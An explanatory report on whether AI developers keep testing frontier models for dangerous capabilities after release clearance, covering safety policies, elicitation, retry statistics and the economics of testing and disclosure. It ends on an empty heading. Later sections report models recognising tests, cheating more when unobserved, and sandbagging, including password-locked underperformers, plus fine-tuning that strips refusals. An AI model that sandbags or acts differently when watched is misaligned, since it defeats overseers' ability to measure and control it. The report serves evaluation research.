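# Whether AI developers keep testing for dangerous capabilities after a model passes a safety bar

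## What it means for a model to pass a safety bar

Before they release a powerful new AI model, the leading developers test whether it could do, or help someone do, something that leads to severe harm on a very large scale, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. These tests, called *dangerous-capability evaluations*, measure what a model is able to do, which can differ a good deal from how it usually behaves. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and a determined user may find a way round the refusal.

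Developers test for dangerous capabilities under policies they write themselves. Each policy sets *capability thresholds*, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. The *safety bar* is the evidence that these policies, or in some places the law, demand before a developer may release a model or put it into wide use. A model passes when the people in charge accept that evidence. What testing follows depends first on how the model passed.

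### The main policies

Three policies come up again and again in this field:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds and commits the maker of Claude to regular public reports on the risks of its models.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas of danger.
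- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated April 2026, sets "Critical Capability Levels" and, for less extreme risks, lower "Tracked Capability Levels".

The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement of 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its precautions from training to release, but it does not appear to have released a new version of the framework by early December 2026. The April 2025 text is therefore still the source for OpenAI's thresholds.

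### From a test score to a judgement

LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions released in July 2024, is a harmless example of this testing. Some of its multiple-choice questions present instructions for a laboratory experiment that contain a mistake. In an invented question of the same style, a student follows instructions for copying a piece of DNA but gets no copies, and the model must choose which of four changes would fix the problem. The answer is not secret, but anyone trying to grow a pathogen from written instructions will also run into failed experiments. Developers therefore use ordinary troubleshooting skill as a stand-in for a skill they would rather not test directly.

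By September 2024, an OpenAI model had scored 75% on these questions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. That old result does not mean the model was almost able to help build a weapon, because OpenAI's own biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and troubleshooting is only part of that. A test is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer separates the stronger from the weaker. Transformer points out that a saturated test does not prove that a model is dangerous. However, the developer loses its old evidence that the model is safe.

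Developers then turn to slower and more expensive methods. In red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous abilities. An *uplift trial* compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help, which tests more directly whether the model would help someone cause harm.

Any result also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, which is called *elicitation*. They can give the model tools, better prompts, extra training (fine-tuning) or more computing power. They usually use a *helpful-only model*, a version without the trained refusals, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for inability. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could extract, but still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

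All three companies rely on human judgement to get from test scores to a decision, though they organise it differently. OpenAI sets an *indicative threshold* in advance for each of its automated tests. A score that reaches it suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. When scores are low, the panel may find that the model is below the capability threshold, but it does not have to.

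Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. The gap between an alert threshold and the level thought dangerous is a *safety buffer*, which has to be wide enough to cover any progress made before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is "still distant", the company may adjust the alert threshold. That is defensible where the test was a crude proxy, but it also means that the company is less constrained by a score fixed in advance than it might seem.

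Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024. Its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and it thought a fixed list might miss new risks or cause false alarms. Instead, it asked its staff for a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. The current policy goes further, stating that Anthropic cannot yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

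Sometimes the evidence is inconclusive and the developer has to act anyway. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the Critical level for hacking, and that it tightened security around the model before it had a firm answer.

### The thresholds themselves

The policies describe thresholds as things a model could do or help people do. OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The table condenses the policies' wording.

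| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | *Non-novel:* significant help to people with basic technical training. *Novel:* a substitute for scarce world-class experts | *High:* meaningful help to novices with known threats. *Critical:* lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat unaided | *Tracked:* material risk of attacks with significant harm. *Critical:* extra expected harm at severe scale (both levels include nuclear and radiological weapons) |
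| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | *High:* removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | *Critical:* enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | *High:* like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. *Critical:* fully automated AI research | *Critical, acceleration:* use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially. *Critical, automation:* could do the work of any Google team that improves AI |
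| Models acting against their operators | Widely relied-on systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results | No threshold; a subject of research | *Tracked:* enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | No threshold | *Critical (exploratory):* changes beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings |

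The word "critical" means different things in different columns. In biology, Google DeepMind's critical level concerns help for people with low to medium resources, which puts it closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. Older Anthropic documents also refer to "AI Safety Levels", such as ASL-3. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these were the sets of protections that the first version of the policy required at each level of ability. Anthropic still uses the labels for its current protections, but no longer uses them to set requirements for future models.

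### Two routes to clearance

A model is *cleared below the threshold* when it passes because testing indicated that it lacks the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of such a model because the model should not have the abilities that a severe-harm scenario requires. For years this was the usual argument for releasing a model, and it depends on the tests having detected any dangerous ability the model has.

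A model is *cleared with safeguards* when it has, or may have, the dangerous ability but passes because the developer judged the protections sufficient. Those protections can include training the model to refuse, automatic filters on requests and answers, monitoring of accounts, and limits on who gets access. Security also matters, because anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers set during training that make it work) can remove the refusals. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the argument changes from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to the claim that it cannot do them while people are watching it very closely.

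OpenAI requires a report that pairs each way the harm could occur with a safeguard and evidence that the safeguard works. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for any model at a critical level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a safety case as a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

How much protection is "sufficient" depends partly on other companies. Google DeepMind considers whether rival models on the market are as capable and less protected, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic originally promised to pause if adequate protections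 were not ready in time. Since February 2026 it has separated the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

Clearance applies to one threshold at a time. The same model can pass with safeguards in biology and below the threshold in AI research, or sit above High and below Critical within a single area. This is why "testing further" can refer to quite different activities:

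```
Do tests and expert judgement point to the dangerous ability?
|
|-- NO --> Cleared below the threshold.
|          Testing further can mean:
|            - the same tests again, to check the result
|            - harder testing, to find ability that was missed
|            - testing a later version, which may have
|              reached the threshold
|
|-- YES, or nobody can rule it out --> Are safeguards sufficient?
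      |
      |-- NO --> Not cleared: strengthen safeguards,
      |          narrow access or hold the model back.
      |
      |-- YES --> Cleared with safeguards.
                  Testing further can mean:
                    - the same tests again, mostly to
                      compare one model with another
                    - harder testing, now of the safeguards
                    - testing a later version, to see
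                      whether the safeguards still fit it
                    - testing for the next threshold up
```

On the first route, all further testing checks whether the model is really below the line. Repeating an identical test on an unchanged model is the least useful, since it can catch little beyond mistakes and chance variation. Testing later versions can reveal more, because the model has changed. One rough measure of that change is *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. For example, a developer that triples its computing while its algorithms become three times as efficient has raised effective compute ninefold.

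On the second route, the developer already assumes that the model has the original ability, so it has much less reason to keep measuring it. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't already address. A new model can therefore fall outside the framework's testing requirement if its abilities don't exceed those the safeguards already account for. Without knowing which route the developer took, one can't tell whether a developer that stops running its old biology tests on such a model is neglecting something or has moved on to the safeguards and the next capability level.

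### Who decides, and what the public sees

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company used this framework in September 2026 to clear GPT-6 Astra with safeguards. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level for hacking, the overview says.

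At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterwards. They need approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

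Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" but doesn't name an office or a person. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement. The last criticism also applies to the other two companies, because each company that wants to release a model also decides whether it can.

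The main public record of a decision is the *system card*, a report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. For major releases, OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, except where it sees a need to protect safety or intellectual property. Google DeepMind publishes safety reports with its results and summarises them in shorter model cards. Anthropic must also publish a *risk report* at regular intervals, whether or not it has a new model to release, covering the risks of all its publicly released models and some internal ones. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, ties disclosure to major deployments, so if the company repeats a test between launches, the public may not find out.

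## Why one passed test does not settle what a model can do

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been given too little time, the wrong tools or too few attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can therefore establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper limit, because nobody has a principled way to check that testers have found everything the model can do. OpenAI also treats what a single round of elicitation finds as a lower limit, because techniques for getting more out of a model keep improving, and it says it will reassess its tests as needed.

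A low score can be wrong from the start because the testers missed an ability the model had. It can also become outdated without any change to the model, because someone finds a better way to use the model or the computing power it needs gets cheaper. This problem is most serious for a model cleared because it scored below the threshold, but it also affects a model cleared with safeguards, because the developer still needs low scores to argue that the model hasn't reached the next threshold.

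### Luck and the number of attempts

Models give different answers on different tries, so even a well-designed test involves some luck. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no successes.

The same calculation can also show how high the true success rate could still be after a tester has seen zero successes in 20 attempts. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which 20 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time: (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 14%. The tester would need 59 straight failures to bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. Testers seldom make that many attempts at long tasks. Five per task is more typical of the research discussed below, and a model with a 5% success rate fails all five about 77% of the time.

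Whether a 5% success rate is dangerous depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry freely and can tell when an attempt has worked has a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 tries. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that hundreds of retries may be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

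Luck also affects the result of a whole test suite, and the developer's rule for when to stop testing matters as much as the test. Suppose a borderline model has a 60% chance of passing each run, which means scoring below the indicative threshold. If the developer can run the suite up to three times and accept any pass, the model passes overall with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If the model has to pass all three times, the probability is 0.6³, or 22%.

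| Chance of passing one run | At least one pass in three | At least two passes in three | Three passes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (borderline) | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| 99% (ability far below the threshold) | almost 100% | almost 100% | 97% |
| 1% (ability far above it) | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |

A developer that accepts a good result straight away but reruns the suite after a bad one, perhaps because it suspects a bug, is in practice using the most lenient rule in the table, even if it doesn't intend to. It could avoid this by deciding beforehand how many times to run the suite and how to combine the results.

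Repeating a test only reduces the effect of chance, though. If every run has the same flaw, the results will consistently underestimate what the model can do.

### More computing power

In many current tests, the model works as an *agent*, which means it runs commands, reads the results and tries again, sometimes for hours. Testers cap the length of each attempt, usually by counting *tokens*, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. If the model reaches the cap before it finishes, the attempt counts as a failure.

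The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular raised these caps on their own hacking exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so there was no obvious place to stop. An average run at the 50-million cap cost about $10, which is little for an attacker, but the bill grows quickly for a tester who must run many tasks many times. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. The institute says its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

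AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, uses a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow hacking tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the hardest ones first. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated attack on a network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

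Newer models also make better use of a large token budget than older ones. AISI estimates that hacking ability over the past year grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that repeats the same test with the same budget on each new model will therefore underestimate the newest model the most, even though the scores look comparable. AISI itself kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in results from May 2026. It explained that without the cap, recent models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a time horizon, so it accepted the underestimate.

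Outside hacking, the gains vary widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger budgets on five public tests, keeping tools and prompts the same. The table compares scores at the largest budget with scores at the budget normally used for published results, or at the top of the range if there is one.

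| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

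Results varied widely between models in the two largest averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. On the two software tests, the gain is small partly because testers already allow such a large token budget. AISI started from 1 million tokens instead and reports a rise of about 25% on the same tests. So how much a re-test adds depends on how large a budget the first test allowed. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

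McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers credited each model with its best answer. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it, and a real user might not know which one to keep. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points if it wasn't.

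AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an attack runs. If that is right, a low hacking score on a small computing budget is weaker evidence of safety than a low score on a set of biology questions. OpenAI's work offers some support for this. When Wallace and colleagues had a model answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, its score didn't improve.

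### Tools, fine-tuning and refusals

The software around a model, known as a *scaffold*, determines what tools the model has and how it keeps track of a long task. Barnett and Thiergart recount the best-known example of a new scaffold's effect, which is now old. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of a certain type in a security test. With the scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. They also cite earlier work in which improvements made after training made models perform as well as much larger ones. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a 2024 METR result in which the choice of elicitation method made more difference than the choice of model version on some agent tasks.

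Not every current model is likely to jump from 5% to 71%, because developers now train models to use tools. Barnett and Thiergart suggested, with little confidence, that later systems might depend less on special scaffolds. In recent studies, it is also hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. AISI, working with Irregular, used a tool that summarised earlier steps so the model could keep working beyond its normal memory limit, but AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the tool.

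In August 2025, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on how fine-tuning affects refusals. It was preparing to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone, including an attacker, could download and retrain. Wallace and colleagues therefore simulated such an attack, with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks and on using a web browser to solve them.

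One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts scored about 20%. The version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. Testing only the release version would have measured how reliably it refused rather than the knowledge it contained.

Some of the increase came from sources other than hidden knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's biology gains to removing refusals and to the browser, and the extra training also taught it some biology. On a short-answer version of LAB-Bench's troubleshooting questions, the model still scored below the experts after training aimed at that skill.

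A developer doesn't need to test every kind of retraining for every release. OpenAI fine-tunes models for testing only in cases such as a release of weights, where attackers could do the same. But the result then applies only to the kind of access the test assumed. If the company later lets customers fine-tune a model, or someone steals the weights, a score obtained with prompts and tools alone no longer covers what people can do with the model.

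### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models ranked the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on how often models would notice a test unprompted, because they asked the models directly. They did not measure whether noticing a test changes what a model does.

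The evidence on that question is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a short experiment, which its author calls "very tentative", that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

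According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, whereas people usually fear that models behave better when tested. The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They respected the warning in 61% of the attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 23% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match the test cases to real ones.

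*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements such as "this is a test" in the reasoning of open-weight models and saw at most small changes in the answers. But it also cites work in which similar changes altered how often models acted covertly.

Developers have started to publish their own figures on test awareness, though these can be hard to interpret. Anthropic examines the internal states of its models during behavioural audits, and a judge model scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that it did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect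 on behaviour, without which a reader can't correct for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

The specific worry with dangerous-capability evaluations is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that a model could lower its scores on these tests, either on someone's instructions or by its own choice. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to try. This shows that the model can sandbag under pressure, but it isn't evidence that it did so in the tests that counted. A model that recognizes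 it is being tested may also look for a way to cheat, which can raise its score.

The best evidence on whether testers would notice a model underperforming comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify which ones. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly flagged all three that performed normally. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

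Identifying which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, turned out to be harder than measuring what they could do. Training on one correct example of a task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made the two kinds harder to tell apart, but a developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why the score rose. Taylor and colleagues built their sandbaggers from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, though, and warn that a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist the training. Training on a different task didn't work. Someone also has to supply the correct example, which Barnett and Thiergart observe is impossible for attacks that no human has thought of.

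If a developer can't overcome sandbagging, OpenAI's framework lets it work from a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. The framework doesn't specify how to arrive at the estimate.

### When another test adds little

Repeating tests changes little when a model is far from the threshold, as the table of stopping rules shows, so developers don't need to keep testing every model indefinitely. In OpenAI's hacking tests on gpt-oss, one thorough attempt to prove the first result wrong was more useful than many repeats would have been. The model never refused the tasks, so refusals weren't hiding any ability, and Wallace and colleagues found that extra hacking training changed its scores no more than chance could explain. Their other methods, including more sampling, added at most four percentage points. The model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, and they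 estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level exercises. They judged even the retrained model less capable overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its High threshold, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

One reply to the argument about lower bounds is that a developer can rule out misuse by finding more of a model's abilities than an attacker could, even if it doesn't find them all. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, since the developer can use a helpful-only model and fine-tuning while an ordinary user can't. But they doubt that current testing is good enough, and the developer loses its advantage if the weights leak. The reply also fails for a model that acts against its operators, because such a model could use abilities that no human managed to draw out. In biology and hacking, though, developers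 can reasonably stop testing once they have tried at least as hard as the attackers they are worried about, provided those attackers' tools haven't improved since.

Repeating a test helps least when the test is a poor proxy for harm. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of a set of security questions correctly, it will probably score similarly on other questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from the set. A developer could repeat the questions until it knew the score to a tenth of a point and still not know whether the model would help someone break into a hospital network. To find that out, it needs a different test, such as an uplift trial or a realistic exercise.

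## What pushes developers to stop or to continue

A realistic exercise or an uplift trial costs far more than another run of the same questions, so a developer needs a reason to pay for one. The usual reason is that the result might change what it does. If the developer would release the model on the same terms whatever the test showed, the test has no value for that decision, however interesting the answer. Economists call this way of pricing a test the *value of information*. In its simplest form, a further test is worth running if

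(chance that it changes the decision) × (loss avoided) > cost of the test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test costs 2 and the harm it might prevent would cost the developer 200. If the test has a 5% chance of changing the decision, it is worth 10 to the developer, which should run it. If the chance is 0.2%, the test is worth only 0.4, and the developer should save its money. But suppose the same harm would cost society as a whole 2,000, because most victims would never recover anything from the developer. The test with a 0.2% chance is then worth 4 to society, twice what it costs, but the developer still has no financial reason to run it. In this example, the same is true of every test with a chance between 0.1% and 1%.

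### How a pass lowers the value of the next test

Each low score reduces a developer's suspicion that its model has a dangerous ability, and so reduces the chance that the next test will find one. In another example with invented numbers, the developer starts with a 1-in-16 suspicion, and each test would detect the ability 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The first test has a 5% chance of finding the ability. After two low scores, the chance for the next test is about 0.2%.

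| Test | Chance it changes the decision | Worth to the developer | Worth to society | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Second | 1.05% | 2.1 | 21 | 2 |
| Third | 0.21% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0.04% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 |

The developer would stop after two tests, but society would want it to run a third and then stop. These figures overstate the value of repeat testing, because they assume that the four tests don't share a flaw, such as a small token budget.

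The suspicion also rises again after a change such as a new version of the model or a better scaffold. But for a model cleared with safeguards, testing the original ability again has almost no chance of changing the decision, so the developer would get more from spending the money on attacking the safeguards or testing for the next threshold.

The formula must also include the cost of acting on a bad result. Suppose new safeguards and a delayed release would cost the developer 170. Acting on the result would then save it only 30, so the test with a 5% chance of a bad result is worth 1.5, less than its cost of 2. The developer would act if it knew about the danger, but it is better off not running the test.

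### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

How much a bad result harms a developer depends partly on who learns of it. Economists have studied this problem in markets where sellers can learn more about a product than buyers can. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached what they called a paradoxical result, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is compulsory.

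The argument assumes that testing is free. Where disclosure is voluntary, buyers know that a silent seller could easily have tested, so they take silence to mean a bad result. Sellers with anything better to report then publish it, which makes buyers think even worse of those who stay silent. Where the law makes sellers publish whatever they find, buyers can assume that a silent seller hasn't tested, so silence no longer suggests a bad result.

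*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes, more realistically, that tests cost money, and cost some firms more than others. Buyers in the model can't tell a firm that never tested from one that is hiding a bad result.

In a hypothetical market, half of the products are safe and half are risky. A firm earns 100 if buyers know its product is safe, 20 if they know it is risky, and 60 if they know only that the odds are even. If the firm has to publish its result, testing earns it 100 half the time and 20 the other half. That averages 60, the same as it would earn without testing, so the firm gains nothing on average from the test.

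If firms may instead withhold their results, and half of them test, those with good results publish them. The silent firms are then a mixture of firms that didn't test and firms that got bad results, and only a third of their products are safe. Buyers allow for this, so a silent firm earns about 47. A firm that tests earns 100 if the result is good and can stay silent and earn 47 if it is bad, which makes the test worth about 27. In the full model, firms can also adjust their prices to what they learn, so a test keeps some value under compulsory disclosure, but always less than under voluntary disclosure.

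Mandatory disclosure gives buyers whatever information firms have, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. They also point out that mandatory disclosure would do no harm if regulators could fully control testing. In practice, regulators control only parts of it. For example, US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. A rule that required a hacking test without specifying the token budget would leave a similar gap.

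Outsiders can't see which tests an AI developer chose not to run, and the developer largely decides how much effort to put into elicitation. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed that this effort can determine whether a model scores zero or beats the experts. A developer that has to publish its scores but can choose how hard it tries can therefore easily avoid learning what its model can do. The form of the test also matters. According to *Test Design*, a paper on certification, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide.

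Other assumptions in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis fit AI developers badly. Their buyers suffer the harm themselves and pay less for a riskier product. Someone who pays for access to an AI model is usually not the victim when another customer misuses it, so a bad finding doesn't necessarily reduce demand. Evidence that a model can hack may even increase demand, since security teams pay for models that can find flaws. The analysis also assumes that firms start with no private knowledge of their own product's risk, whereas AI developers use their models every day and measure coding and scientific skill to sell them. A developer can choose not to pay for a biology uplift trial, but it would find it hard not to notice that its new model is good at breaking software. The disclosure problem is therefore most serious for expensive tests with no commercial use.

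### Stopping at the approval standard

Even a developer that hides nothing may stop testing once it has enough evidence to pass. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that runs drug trials to persuade a regulator. The evidence arrives gradually, and both sides see it. The company pays for the trials and earns a fixed amount on approval, whether the drug is good or bad. The regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. Neither side can reverse the decision.

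Suppose that a regulator gains 1 from approving a good drug and loses 9 from approving a bad one (the numbers are invented). The regulator breaks even when q × 1 = (1 − q) × 9, where q is the probability that the drug is good, which gives q = 90%. In the simplest version of the model, the company can apply only once and the regulator must say yes or no. The company then stops its research as soon as the probability reaches 90%, so one in ten of the drugs approved this way is bad. It has no interest in the truth for its own sake, and another trial would cost money and might lose it an approval it could already have had.

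A regulator that can send the company back for more evidence will ask for more than 90%. But the company then gives up earlier on doubtful drugs, because approval requires more evidence. Henry and Ottaviani find that the regulator does better if it commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise set, so that the company keeps researching for longer.

A developer whose model has just scored below an indicative threshold is in a similar position to the company at 90%. More tests of the same model can only put its clearance at risk. The comparison breaks down in several places, though:

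- The developer, under its own policy, is both the applicant and the judge, so it can also move the standard.
- It doesn't have to publish every result.
- It can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Only a release of weights is close to irreversible.
- Its benefit from a release is not fixed, because it may have to pay damages or lose its reputation if the model causes harm. Henry and Ottaviani note that their model can allow for this, at the price of more complicated cases.

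Unlike their drug company, an AI developer that can't show a model is safe enough without protections can add protections and release it anyway. This can weaken the incentive to keep testing, as Anthropic's experience in biology shows. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either, so the company applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. After that, clearer evidence about the models' biology abilities was much less likely to change its decision, although it might still have helped persuade other companies and governments to act.

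*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a market in which evidence about a product keeps arriving after launch and someone can still withdraw it. Without regulation, the firm in the model launches at once and never withdraws the product, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. That changes if the firm has to pay for harm or a regulator can order a withdrawal.

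Their model assumes that information after launch has no direct cost. A developer does learn something from monitoring its customers, but monitoring doesn't reveal an ability that nobody has tried to use. To find it, the developer has to keep paying for tests.

There is a reasonable argument for not revisiting some approvals. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines when a regulator should promise not to review an approval again. It considers activities, such as mergers, whose effects become known only once they are under way and which are costly to undo. The argument applies much better to a merger, or to a model whose weights are already public, than to a model whose developer can quickly tighten a filter.

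### When the test itself does harm

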